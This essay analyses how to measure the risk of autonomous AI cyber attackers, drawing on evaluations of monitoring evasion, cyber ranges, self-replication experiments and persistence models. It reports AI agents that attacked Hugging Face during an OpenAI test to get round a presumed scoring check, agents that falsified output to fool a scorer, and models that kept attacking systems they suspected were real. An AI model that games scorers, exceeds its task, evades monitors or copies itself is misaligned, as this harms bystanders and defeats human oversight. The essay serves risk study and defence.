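Loss-of-control score = misaligned motive × harm-enabling capability × monitoring evasion

They broke these into 13 aspects, including power-seeking, cyber skill, deception and autonomy (which other researchers score separately), and measured them with 29 sets of tasks. They then ran 13 models through 400 simulated scenarios and counted a failure when a model achieved a harmful goal and a monitoring system missed it. The correlation between a model's score and its average failure rate was 0.84, so the score accounted for about 70 per cent of the differences between models. The score was much worse at predicting which scenarios a model would fail in, with a correlation of 0.57, or about a third of the variation.

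Capability alone didn't explain the differences. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro had similar abilities, but Gemini 3 Pro failed more often. Huang and colleagues attribute this to its greater success at evading the monitor.

The 0.84 applies to scenarios the researchers built by combining one motive, one capability and one way of evading monitoring from their own list. The study shows that measuring these elements separately predicts what happens when the same researchers combine them. This is useful because the separate tests take fewer resources, but the study doesn't show that they predict events outside the laboratory.

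Like Singer's, the formula is also weak when one factor is close to zero. The July agents were trying to pass a test that OpenAI had told them to take, which doesn't sound like a misaligned motive. Huang and colleagues partly cover such cases by counting "curiosity", defined as exploring beyond the authorised task, as a motive, but a model that scored low on the motives they count could still do what OpenAI's agents did.

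Delaney and colleagues leave a different gap because they exclude harm that a model causes when a task is beyond its abilities. An agent that wipes a patient database because it misread an instruction has no motive under any definition, but the hospital still loses its records. NIST's older category of accidents still covers such cases better.

### Can anyone measure these things reliably?

A single propensity score may mean little, because propensity changes with the situation. Renaming a tool nearly quadrupled o4-mini's score. After the July incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises outside systems during ExploitGym. Preliminary experiments found that the rate could drop more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the harness and instructions used in OpenAI's products.

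Propensity varies with the test conditions, but it is still worth measuring, as is capability, which depends on the harness. Evaluators should report propensity together with the conditions, and test the conditions that matter for the decision at hand. A company building a test environment should look at the worst figure, and a customer should look at the figure for the product they will use. The number of runs also matters. Suppose an agent attacks an outside system in one run out of 50 without safeguards and in one out of 5,000 with them (both figures are invented). The safeguards make attacks a hundred times rarer, but a million similar runs would still produce about 200 attacks.

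Even that sum holds only if each run is independent, and in July the runs weren't. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), carried out with a researcher from the safety organisation Redwood Research, found that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them used the message board, and about 700, at most a few per cent of the total, joined the attack on Hugging Face. But of the 533 agents already established on the board when the attack began, more than 90 per cent quickly joined. Some of that is selection, because agents with impossible tasks were the most likely to find the board. The rest seems to be influence between agents, which PropensityBench would miss because it tests one agent at a time.

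Models may also behave differently when they are being tested. If a model behaves better whenever its input looks like an evaluation, the measured propensity will be too low. Anthropic's incidents show that the error can go the other way, because one model behaved worse when it believed it was in a test. SecurityBrief, a technology news site, reports that this model, Mythos 5, suspected that it had reached the open internet but convinced itself that it was still in a simulation, and carried on. Of the other two models involved, Opus 4.7 recognised that the systems were real and carried on anyway, while an internal research model also recognised this and stopped.

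The best available remedy is to check staged tests against records of what models do in ordinary work, which Delaney and colleagues also ask for. But records have problems too, since agents had falsified output in about 7 per cent of the roughly 1,300 transcripts that METR studied, although the cases METR noticed were small trials. The agents' written reasoning showed that they hoped to fool the automated scorer, but METR found no sign in it that they meant to fool people.

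The objection to the word "motive" is harder to answer, because accounts of what the July agents were trying to do kept changing. On July 21, OpenAI described the models as "hyperfocused" on finding solutions to the test. A week later, Forlini wrote that the AI hadn't known it was hacking. METR reported in August that the agents had recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside the task, and that their main aim was to learn how the test was scored. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to generate the correct answers, but they expected the scorer to check their method and wanted to find a way round that check. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never switched on any such check.

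Hundreds of agents attacked a company to defeat a safeguard that didn't exist. Hiding the answers more carefully in response to the July explanation would not have helped, because the agents already had them.

These frameworks have a reasonable defense for using the word "motive", but if it means only that an agent might attempt something, "propensity" is less likely to be misunderstood. METR defines motive as whether agents might attempt harmful actions, which implies nothing about wishes or feelings. Huang and colleagues state that AI systems are not human actors and rely only on a parallel in the conditions that lead to harm. Sehwag and colleagues assume that their models bear no malice.

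The reasons behind the behaviour are still worth investigating because they affect the remedy. If impossible tasks drove the agents to cheat, removing those tasks should reduce the cheating, and a developer can rerun the test to find out. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Dubach recommends separating what the models did, what the surrounding system allowed, and what Hugging Face confirmed. Claims about motive should also be kept separate from the record, because they are explanations of it and can turn out to be wrong even if the record doesn't change.

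### What human intent is still good for

Human intent still matters alongside these measures because deterrence depends on it. A subpoena won't deter a model, but it may well affect what an AI company's managers allow next time. Arrests and sanctions are as effective as they were before against criminals and states that use agents on purpose.

Intent also matters once an attack has begun. On July 16, Hugging Face knew that an AI agent system had broken in, and it reported the incident to the police. It guessed, sensibly but wrongly, that the attacker was using either a commercial model with its safeguards defeated or an open-weight model without any. A gang might have demanded a ransom or sold the data, and a state might have quietly kept its access for later. Once the two companies knew that a test had gone wrong, they could compare evidence and repair the damage together. Hugging Face had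 not been able to tell from the technical traces alone which of these situations it was in.

People still choose most of the targets. OpenAI expects attackers to adopt groups of cooperating agents and aim them deliberately at organisations, so a potential victim will want to know who would gain from attacking it. Knowing that would not have helped Hugging Face in July, because the agents picked it after inferring that it might hold material related to their test. It also would not have helped the holders of the four accounts on other services, two of which the agents used as a relay and a place to store data. An agent working for a criminal could target bystanders in the same way, so knowing the criminal's intent would help identify the first victim but would be little help in identifying the others.

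## How is the autonomy of an AI attacker measured?

In the GTG-1002 espionage campaign, Claude did most of the work, but people picked the targets and approved the important moves. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July picked their target themselves. Both systems were highly autonomous, and a single autonomy score would hide this difference between them.

The word can refer to at least four things, and current tests capture some of them much better than others:

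| What "autonomy" can mean | Example | How well current tests capture it |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the work done without a person | Claude's estimated 80 to 90 per cent of GTG-1002's tactical work | Poorly, because most tests allow no human help and so fix the share at 100 per cent |
| Length of task completed | Finishing a job that would take an expert two hours | Well, until models can finish the longest tasks in the test |
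| Choice of the next step | Getting only a goal and working out a route to it | Partly, and best where the testers planned no route |
| Choice of target | OpenAI's agents picking Hugging Face | Hardly at all, because the testers normally name the target |

The share of steps an AI agent carries out is a natural way to describe its autonomy in a real campaign, but that share depends on what counts as a step. An agent that makes 99 of a campaign's 100 decisions has done 99 per cent of the work by this measure, even if a person chose which hospital to attack.

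OpenAI's safety policy treats a model choosing its own next step as a warning sign. A model can reach the policy's "Critical" level for cybersecurity by devising and carrying out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets "given only a high level desired goal".

Choosing a target reflects a model's propensity more than its capability. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, has tested this propensity by simulating security exercises and recording whether models attacked anything outside the exercise. In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made such attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models.

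### Time horizons

The length of task a model can complete is the easiest of these to track over the years, and AISI tracks it with a measure called a time horizon. In each of AISI's self-contained tasks, a model must find and exploit a weakness in a target system. AISI measured the tasks' length by timing human experts on more than a third of them and using experts' estimates for the rest. It then runs a model on all the tasks, fits a curve showing how success falls as tasks get longer, and finds the length at which the model succeeds 80 per cent of the time.

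A model's time horizon is the difficulty of the tasks it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the tasks take an expert rather than by how long the model runs. Suppose a model succeeds in 19 of 20 runs on tasks that take an expert five minutes, 16 of 20 on 16-minute tasks, and 10 of 20 on hour-long tasks (figures invented here). Its time horizon is 16 minutes at 80 per cent reliability and an hour at 50 per cent. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, reports an 80 per cent time horizon of 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5. That figure applies only to similar tasks and to AISI's limit of 2.5 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) per task.

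In November 2025, AISI estimated that the time horizon of the best models was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, measured from late 2024. The newer rate multiplies the horizon by about 5.9 in a year, compared with about 2.8 at the older rate.

The February estimate doesn't depend much on any one model. Leaving out each model in turn gave estimates between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's separate tests of software engineering. The similar result is reassuring, but the two sets of tests cover many of the same models, so they aren't fully independent.

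Then Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 beat both trends by so much that AISI could no longer measure them properly with its tasks. To find the length at which a model's success drops to 80 per cent, the testers need tasks that the model often fails. AISI's longest task took an expert 12 hours, and only six took eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time. GPT-5.5 always completed five of them, and solved the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the token limit. With no limit, success rates were so high that AISI couldn't calculate a horizon.

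The tasks therefore couldn't show which of the two models was better, or by how much. Epoch AI, a research group, separated them more clearly by combining about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of which test how well a model can build exploits. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, while GPT-5.5 was only two to three months ahead, so GPT-5.5 looks much less exceptional than it does on AISI's tasks alone.

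### Simulated networks

Unlike a single long task, an attack on a company involves dozens of connected steps on many machines. AISI tests how well models carry out such attacks with cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model attacks from start to finish. Its experts place the weaknesses in a sequence, and the model starts with access to the network.

*The Last Ones* is a simulated company network with 32 steps, from first looking around to taking over the whole network. AISI estimates that it would take a human expert 20 hours. *Cooling Tower* is shorter, with seven steps, and simulates an attack on an industrial control system, as Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes it. The results below combine the May figures with those in AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April:

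| Model | *The Last Ones* | *Cooling Tower* |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 attempts | No success reported |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April version | 3 of 10 | Failed |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | No success reported |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

The two versions of Mythos Preview have the same name, so a threat assessment that listed models by name would miss the change. But ten attempts are too few to estimate a success rate precisely. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true rate of about 7 to 65 per cent, and six in ten with about 26 to 88 per cent, so the improvement on *The Last Ones* could be luck. The later version also completed *Cooling Tower*, which no model had done before, and this makes a real improvement more likely.

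Counting only completed attempts also ignores partial progress. On *The Last Ones*, the April version of Mythos Preview completed 22 of the 32 steps on average and Opus 4.6 completed 16, a much smaller gap than one might expect from knowing only which model finished first. But counting steps doesn't measure how well a model would do on later steps if it gets stuck early. In April, Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary office-computer part of *Cooling Tower*, so its failure was little evidence of whether it could attack industrial equipment.

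These networks had no active defenders, and a model was not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI had also placed an attack route in them. A model still had to find the route and choose its own steps along it, but it could succeed by recognising known kinds of weakness one after another.

### Zero Energy

AISI spent five months building a harder range with no planted route. *Zero Energy* simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research. Its protections include a dedicated workstation for administrators, encrypted or signed internal traffic, and software that watches each machine for signs of attack. The American security company SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports that the review found no complete route to the goal. AISI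 predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

Two did. The results appeared on December 1 in AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026):

| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
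| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An unrelated technical fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, and its fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve of its runs, which makes a true success rate below about 74 per cent unlikely but doesn't rule out occasional failures.

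The models received only an objective, so this is AISI's best evidence so far about an AI system choosing its own next step. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* reports that the models formed hypotheses about how the protected services worked, designed experiments to test them, combined what they learned from different machines, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges.

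Several conditions made the attack easier than a real one would be. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, which OpenAI's ordinary customers can't do. No security team, human or AI, was responding to alerts. A Windows feature that protects stored credentials was off because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the machines lacked the latest security updates. The models also only had to recover a protected form of one administrator's password, which would give them control of the research systems. They didn't have to find valuable data, remove it or stay hidden afterwards.

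The most awkward problem was a misconfigured router, which let the models reach protected internal services from their starting machine without first breaking into the company's outer computers, although they still had no login details. AISI, quoted by Mathur in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, describes this as starting "from a position of assumed compromise". *Zero Energy* therefore shows what the models can do once they have a way into a network, but not whether they could have got in from outside. AISI plans to test the two starting positions separately in its next version.

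The router error matters less for comparing models, because GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had the same advantage and still failed every time. The error is also realistic, since real networks contain many mistakes that expert reviews have missed.

Other conditions made the test harder than many real attacks. The simulated company had no old, forgotten systems and no staff who might open a malicious email, and the models had no internet access. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said the network might be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*.

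In the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), Haigh said the result doesn't prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British companies' networks by themselves. He advised organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date.

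For the hospital in the earlier example, this means reviewing risks it once accepted, such as an old server that was too obscure for a skilled attacker to bother with. Obscurity protects that server less when a run costs $168. Haigh acknowledged that only the urgency of his other advice is new. He recommends that organisations take systems off the internet if they don't need to be there, fix flaws in exposed systems within hours rather than days, protect administrators' accounts, and keep tested backups.

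The word "hardened" has no standard definition, which may explain why results from another evaluator, Irregular, seem to contradict AISI's. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* concluded that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but found no successful attacks on "fully hardened targets", while AISI calls *Zero Energy* hardened. A network with recent updates missing and one credential protection switched off may be hardened by the standards of most companies but not by Irregular's. Both results can be right, but a reader who sees only the word "hardened" won't learn which defences a model got past.

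### The same model in a different system

GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on *Zero Energy* used about 29 times as many tokens as AISI allows in its time-horizon tests. That limit would have cut off a typical run early and made the model look incapable.

Token budgets affect nearly all of these results. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, from July, reports that no model completed *The Last Ones* with fewer than 30 million tokens. It also reports that an agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour's task, and billions for a week's work. A fixed budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, which matter most for measuring autonomy.

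In earlier work, AISI found that each doubling of the token budget adds roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. If a doubling adds five points (an invented figure), going from 2.5 million tokens to 80 million takes five doublings and adds 25 points. Each further gain of the same size takes more tokens than the last, so an attacker with a large budget can get results that a tester with a small one would miss.

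For the best models in the July study, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the time horizon from about two hours to 14. The higher figure is less certain. AISI's longest task in May took 12 hours, so unless AISI has added longer ones, the 14-hour figure is extrapolated from shorter tasks.

AISI keeps the low token limit so that researchers can compare new models with old ones on equal terms. But newer models make better use of extra tokens, so the limit holds them back more. Over the past year, the trend in time horizons was about 60 per cent steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. The measured doubling time therefore depends partly on the token budget.

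The harness can make as much difference. The consulting firm Booz Allen publishes a ranking called the Cyber Weapon Index, which it introduced in Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026). Each model controlled an attacking machine and issued commands one at a time, with no supporting software. The index is the average of two scores out of 100:

Cyber Weapon Index = (vulnerability research + progress through an attack) ÷ 2

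In Booz Allen's index of 18 models, Claude Mythos ranked first with a score of 80, and Claude Sonnet 5 ranked 15th with 13. When Booz Allen gave Sonnet an attack harness, it "rivaled" Mythos. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* treats this as closing a gap of 67 points, but Booz Allen's report gives no index score for Sonnet with the harness. The result is good evidence that a harness can turn a weak attacker into a strong one, though it offers little evidence of how much the harness adds.

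Averaging also makes the index a poor measure of autonomy. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and the Chinese model Kimi K3 both scored 38 on the index. For progress through an attack, Muse Spark scored 56 and sometimes took full control of the network, while Kimi scored 38 and never did. Their overall scores were equal because Kimi was better at finding software flaws.

By late October, Booz Allen's *Cyber Weapon Index* (2026) covered 30 models, with Claude Opus 5 in the lead. The firm says some models refused to attack because it lacked special access from the provider, so their positions reflect their safeguards as well as their abilities. In *There’s now a Cyber Weapon Index* (2026), the security practitioner Adrian Sanabria points out that the firm doesn't say what the attacks cost, which could determine whether criminals use them. Booz Allen sells defences against AI attackers and launched one alongside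 the index. This is a reason to put more weight on what the models did than on the firm's warnings about what comes next, though it doesn't make the scores wrong.

Booz Allen's most useful conclusion, which AISI's results independently support, is that assessors should judge the whole system and not the model alone. The system includes the exact model version, its harness and tools, its token budget, any active safeguards, and the access it starts with. Changing any of these can make a failed attack succeed, so a claim like "this model can't take over a company network" is incomplete unless it specifies them.

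Tests of whole systems can't cover every harness and every budget. The best a tester can do is build a strong system and treat the result as a minimum, as AISI did with *Zero Energy*. Tests of the model alone are still useful for comparing developers' products, but they are a bad basis for reassuring a hospital, which can't control what software its attackers will use.

### Defenders who fight back, and people who help

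None of AISI's published ranges includes a security team, which could disconnect a machine, change passwords or watch an intruder to learn its goal. GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15 hours on *Zero Energy*. That would give a watchful team plenty of time to intervene, but it might not help a hospital where nobody checks the alerts until Monday. According to Diario TI, Haigh similarly said that such attacks would be detectable, but that this helps only if defenders react in time.

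Limited evidence suggests that stealth is improving more slowly than other skills. In Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Astra had a 100 per cent success rate in vulnerability research and exploitation, compared with 85 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but the two models scored almost the same on evasion (52 and 51 per cent). However, these were separate exercises, and a model that evades detection half the time in them could do much worse over a long attack, where one mistake may expose it.

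Booz Allen reports that its own countermeasures reduced attackers' success by more than 95 per cent. Defenders need figures like this, but the company has a commercial interest in promoting the methods it tested. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* argues that evaluators should now include active defenders, since models may soon complete nearly every task in passive networks. AISI intends to do this. It will make results harder to compare, because a model's score will also depend on how good the defenders were.

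Unaided success also differs from uplift, the extra success that a human attacker gains by using AI. AISI did not measure uplift on *Zero Energy*. A model that fails alone may be very useful to someone who can get it past the one step where it is stuck. An elite team that could already do the job may not succeed much more often by using a model that can do it alone, though the model might let the team attack many more targets.

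A little human help could make an AI attacker much more likely to succeed. Suppose a model has a 95 per cent chance of completing each step of a 32-step attack, and one failure ends the attempt. If the steps are independent, it finishes about 19 per cent of the time. If a person can rescue half of the failures, the chance of completing each step rises to 97.5 per cent and the pair finishes about 44 per cent of the time, although the person rescues fewer than one step per attempt on average. Real steps aren't independent, and a person couldn't fix some failures, but tests without people can't measure this kind of effect.

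Help can also come from another AI system. RAND observed one model using progress that a different model had already made on the same target, which saved time and money.

To measure uplift directly, researchers would need to give people of similar skill the same targets, let only some participants use the AI, and compare how often they succeed, how long they take and how many targets they get through. Uplift would probably differ between beginners and experts, so results from one group wouldn't apply to the other. Such trials are slower and more expensive than running a model overnight, which may be why the public record has far more results for AI systems working alone.

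## What does persistence mean, and how could it be measured?

GPT-6 Astra took a median of almost 43 hours to get through AISI's hardest simulated network, and the test ended there. A real attacker would still have to find what it came for and avoid being removed, perhaps for months. Security analysts call this ability to remain in a network "persistence", but the word has two meanings that are easy to confuse.

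Persistence on a network is an attacker's ability to keep access to a compromised system, for example after a restart or password change. ATT&CK lists it as a tactic. Persistence of an operation is the ability of an attack campaign to keep running despite setbacks and without further human help.

An attacker can have lasting access to a network without a lasting operation, or the reverse. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), which summarises a year of investigations by Google's incident-response firm Mandiant, describes a backdoor that survived restarts and ordinary clean-ups and stayed in networks for nearly 400 days. If the police arrested everyone who knew how to use it, the backdoor would still be there but the operation would be over. A gang that loses its access to one hospital and starts attacking another the same afternoon has lost its access but kept its operation going.

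### Agents built to last

In March 2026, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, described what it calls highly autonomous cyber-capable agents (HACCAs). These are AI systems that could plan and carry out complex attacks on well-defended networks for weeks or months without continuous human oversight. To qualify, a system must reach at least OC3 on RAND's scale, which IAPS equates to ten experienced hackers working for several months with up to $1 million.

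IAPS divides the necessary abilities into two sets. Offensive capabilities cover carrying out multi-stage attacks, including hiding and keeping access. Operational capabilities cover keeping the agent itself running, which includes setting up infrastructure, coordinating copies, obtaining computing power and money, avoiding shutdown, and adapting. The two sets roughly match the two meanings of persistence, since offensive capabilities keep an agent inside the victim's network, while operational capabilities let the campaign continue after defenders have removed the agent.

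Human operators could do some of the work, such as setting up servers or restarting a failed agent. But each time they step in, they may leave traces that help investigators identify them, which gives them a reason to let the agent do this work itself.

Computing power is the main limit on how long an AI agent could sustain a cyber campaign. IAPS estimates that an early highly autonomous cyber-capable agent (HACCA) would need tens to hundreds of H100s, a type of Nvidia chip used in data centres. The agent could rent or steal computing power, but a cloud provider can cut off its access. It could also buy its own chips, but that takes a lot of money and people to install them. An agent that used a closed-weight model would also depend on the model's provider, which could ban its accounts. The agent would also have trouble getting and using money, because banks deal with legal persons and stolen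 funds have to be laundered.

IAPS suggests that HACCAs might become feasible between 2028 and 2030, based on extending the trends in time horizons to about a month of human work. The 2030 date relies on AISI's old doubling time of eight months. With the newer figure of 4.7 months, the same calculation gives spring 2028.

Neither date is a forecast of persistence, though. A model could complete a month's worth of hacking in a test but be unable to keep paying for a server. IAPS itself notes that the tests behind these trends leave out long-term secrecy and the coordination of many agents.

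### Does software need supplies?

In *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, Dubber and Lazar (2025) reach a more alarming conclusion about similar agents operated by states. They compare a robot weapon that escapes its operators' control to an industrial accident, because it soon runs out of fuel and ammunition. Software, they argue, doesn't need such supplies. A military agent could copy itself around the world, spread parts of its model across many machines and keep spares of each part. The remaining parts would replace any that defenders removed, and nobody could be sure of having found them all.

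They expect states to build such agents as soon as they can. A threat to cut off electricity or water is a useful way to coerce an enemy, and an automatic system could retaliate even if its government had been destroyed. Fear of falling behind would also push states to deploy agents before testing them fully, making them more likely to lose control of one.

The two accounts contradict each other on supplies, and IAPS has the better argument. Agents don't need fuel, but they do need chips and electricity, which somebody has to pay for. To the objection that copying such large files would expose an agent, Dubber and Lazar reply that thieves have taken hundreds of gigabytes from big organisations without anyone noticing in time. This is decent evidence that an agent could be copied undetected. But the copy would also have to run on somebody's expensive chips every day, and the data thefts don't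 show that this would go unnoticed for months.

One reply to the objection that autonomous systems break down in unfamiliar conditions is that two worms, WannaCry and NotPetya, did more than $14 billion of damage in 2017 although neither could adapt. Those worms show that crude software can do enormous damage. But they were a few hundred kilobytes each and ran on ordinary computers, so they don't show that an AI agent could spread as widely.

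Dubber and Lazar acknowledged in June 2025 that they knew of no public evidence that anyone had deployed such an agent, and they regarded a reliable planning component as possible but not yet achieved. They also accepted that running one model across distant machines is slow and difficult. They predicted that building a complete attacker would mostly require integrating existing tools, and AISI's results on simulated networks without defenders have since supported that prediction. The worldwide self-repairing network is still a projection, as is the claim that states will rush to deploy one.

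### What agents have done in tests

Copying has moved further from prediction towards demonstration than any other part of the argument. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an agent could break into a server and install a working model and harness there. In some runs, the new copy then had to do the same to another server.

Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4 are closed-weight models that couldn't copy themselves, so they installed an open-weight model called Qwen instead. Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81 per cent of the runs in which it didn't refuse, compared with 6 per cent for Opus 4, released nine months earlier. Qwen3.6-27B, a small version of Qwen, copied itself in 33 per cent of runs. In a longer trial, it spread from a machine in Canada to servers in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, before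 the researchers stopped it. It had one instruction at the start and no human help.

The servers were very easy targets. Each had a single simple weakness, no defences, and the chips needed to run the model. The researchers also told the agent where to find the servers. Air and colleagues think finding suitable machines on the open internet would probably be the main obstacle in practice.

Whether copies would multiply depends on how many attempts each one gets before somebody removes it. At a 33 per cent success rate, a copy needs four attempts to leave more than one successor on average. A larger Qwen model succeeded in only about 6 per cent of attempts against the third server in a chain, and at that rate a copy needs 16 or so. Each successful replication took 30 to 60 minutes, so a defender who needs days to notice would probably be too late, leaving only a shortage of suitable machines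 to stop the spread.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, covers more of the operational skills, including obtaining money and computing power. The best model of early 2023 succeeded on these tests less than 5 per cent of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60 per cent of the time. The leading models were better at obtaining money and computing power than at copying themselves onto new machines and keeping access to them. The tests were simplified, and AISI judged that models were unlikely to replicate themselves in real conditions. The newer result for Claude Opus 4.6 suggests that models have since improved at installing copies, but it provides no evidence about whether they can keep access when someone is trying to take it away.

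### One per cent a day

A small calculation shows what time adds to a threat assessment. Suppose an agent inside a hospital's network has a 1 per cent chance each day of reaching the patient database (an invented figure). If nobody ever removes it, its chance of succeeding within n days is:

1 − 0.99ⁿ

For the chance of removal, Mandiant's investigations provide a rough guide. Kutscher reports a median of 14 days before victims learned of an intrusion, and 122 days in espionage cases. If the chance of detection were the same every day, those medians would correspond to about 5 per cent and 0.6 per cent a day. Suppose that detection leads to immediate removal, and that each day the agent makes its attempt before the defenders look for it. With a daily chance of success p and a daily chance of removal d, the formula becomes:

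Chance of success = p × (1 − qⁿ) ÷ (1 − q), where q = (1 − p) × (1 − d)

Here q is the chance that a day passes with neither success nor removal.

| Daily chance of removal | 1 day | 30 days | 180 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 26% | 84% |
| 0.6% (espionage median) | 1% | 24% | 59% |
| 5% (overall median) | 1% | 14% | 17% |

A one-day test would give the same result in all three cases. After 180 days, an agent that faces no removal is five times as likely to have succeeded as one with a 5 per cent chance of being removed each day. At that 5 per cent rate, nearly all the risk comes in the first month or two, and the agent's chance of success would not exceed 17 per cent even over ten years.

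The removal rates are approximate. They come from intrusions that somebody eventually found, and gangs that demand a ransom reveal their own intrusions. Defenders may also need time to remove an intruder after detecting it.

The 17 per cent figure also holds only if removal ends the operation. At that removal rate, an intrusion lasts about 17 days on average before it succeeds or fails, so an operation that starts again immediately could make about ten attempts in 180 days. If its odds are the same each time, its overall chance of success returns to about 84 per cent, the same as if the hospital had no detection. Removing an agent helps only if the agent loses something, such as time, money or a way in that the hospital has since closed.

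### Why detection belongs in the measure

The same agent had an 84 per cent chance of persisting in one row of the table and a 17 per cent chance in another, and only the defenders differed. A figure for an agent's persistence on a network therefore means little without a description of who was trying to remove it.

*Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (Lohn, 2026) models large numbers of attackers who each learn from their failures. In one example, 100,000 attackers face 15 defences. Each try has a 5 per cent chance of breaking a defence, which then stays broken for that attacker, and a 5 per cent chance of getting the attacker caught. Lohn puts the chance of at least one complete breach below 5 per cent. Doubling the detection rate cuts that chance to about one in 100 million, whereas doubling the number of attackers only doubles it.

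The 5 per cent looks much too low. The formula assumes that every attacker has the average number of failed tries, 285, but some will be lucky and have fewer. When breaking through and being caught are equally likely, an attacker gets past each defence about half the time, and past all 15 about once in 33,000 campaigns. Out of 100,000 attackers, about three would succeed, so a breach is close to certain.

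The case for detection still holds after this correction. If the detection rate doubles, an attacker gets past each defence only about a third of the time, and the chance that any of the 100,000 gets past all 15 falls to around 1 per cent. Doubling the number of attackers would raise that to about 2 per cent. Detection has such a large effect because an attacker has to avoid it at every defence.

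Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026) build on this work in a report for IAPS about detecting offensive agents. They argue that defences should not only block an agent but also force it to keep trying, because every new attempt is another chance to notice and expel it. They want governments and companies to put detection first, partly because defenders can't disrupt an operation they haven't found.

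They also expect agents to be harder to detect than human intruders. Much security software looks for patterns from earlier attacks, but agents can keep changing their code and behaviour. Irregular warned that attackers can split a campaign among several AI providers. Agents could also attack many organisations at once and trigger so many serious alerts that security teams can't investigate them all.

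Much of this is still expectation, and Mittelsteadt and colleagues admit that knowledge of how such agents behave is "almost entirely lacking". Some evidence goes against these expectations. Irregular found almost no improvement in evasion between two recent OpenAI models. Copying a model can also be conspicuous, since the larger Qwen model in the replication tests took up about 119 gigabytes and needed powerful chips. A transfer like that might well go unnoticed at an AI company, where it is routine, but it would look very odd at a hospital.

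In *A Novel Model of Cyber Combat* (2024), from the American research organisation CNA, modelled intrusions end very quickly unless attackers are several orders of magnitude better at avoiding detection than defenders are at detecting them. Real espionage intrusions often last for months, which seems to contradict this. Kutscher suggests that espionage groups avoid the contest between evasion and detection that CNA modelled by choosing routers and similar devices, which usually have no monitoring software. An AI agent could hide a backdoor in the same places. But these devices have very little storage, so the AI model would have to run somewhere else, where someone might find it or cut off its computing power.

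### Five things to measure

These sources suggest five measures, and researchers have made much more progress on some than on others:

| Measure | What it would record | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Time between human interventions | How long the agent works before it needs a person | A median of 43 hours for GPT-6 Astra, with no defenders |
| Daily chance of removal | How often a stated kind of defence finds the agent and expels it | Mandiant's medians, which cover intrusions of all kinds |
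| Recovery after losing access | How often the agent gets back in, and how quickly | AISI's simplified tests of keeping access come closest |
| Running cost per day | Computing power, servers and accounts | Rental prices from Air and colleagues |
| Survival after a takedown | The share of copies still working after defenders remove those they have found | Air and colleagues made a chain of copies but stopped it themselves |

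Running cost is the easiest to estimate. The chip that ran Qwen3.6-27B rents for $1 to $2 an hour, or $24 to $48 a day, so 180 days would cost about $4,300 to $8,600. That is within the $10,000 that RAND's scale allows for a single OC2 operation. A HACCA with 100 H100s, at the $2.50 to $4 per chip per hour implied by the same source, would cost $6,000 to $9,600 a day, or about $1.1 million to $1.7 million over 180 days. That is more than an OC3 group's whole budget for an operation. For now, an agent cheap enough for an amateur to run for months is probably much less capable than the one IAPS describes. IAPS expects the gap to narrow because the computing power needed for a given level of ability has been falling by a factor of two or three each year.

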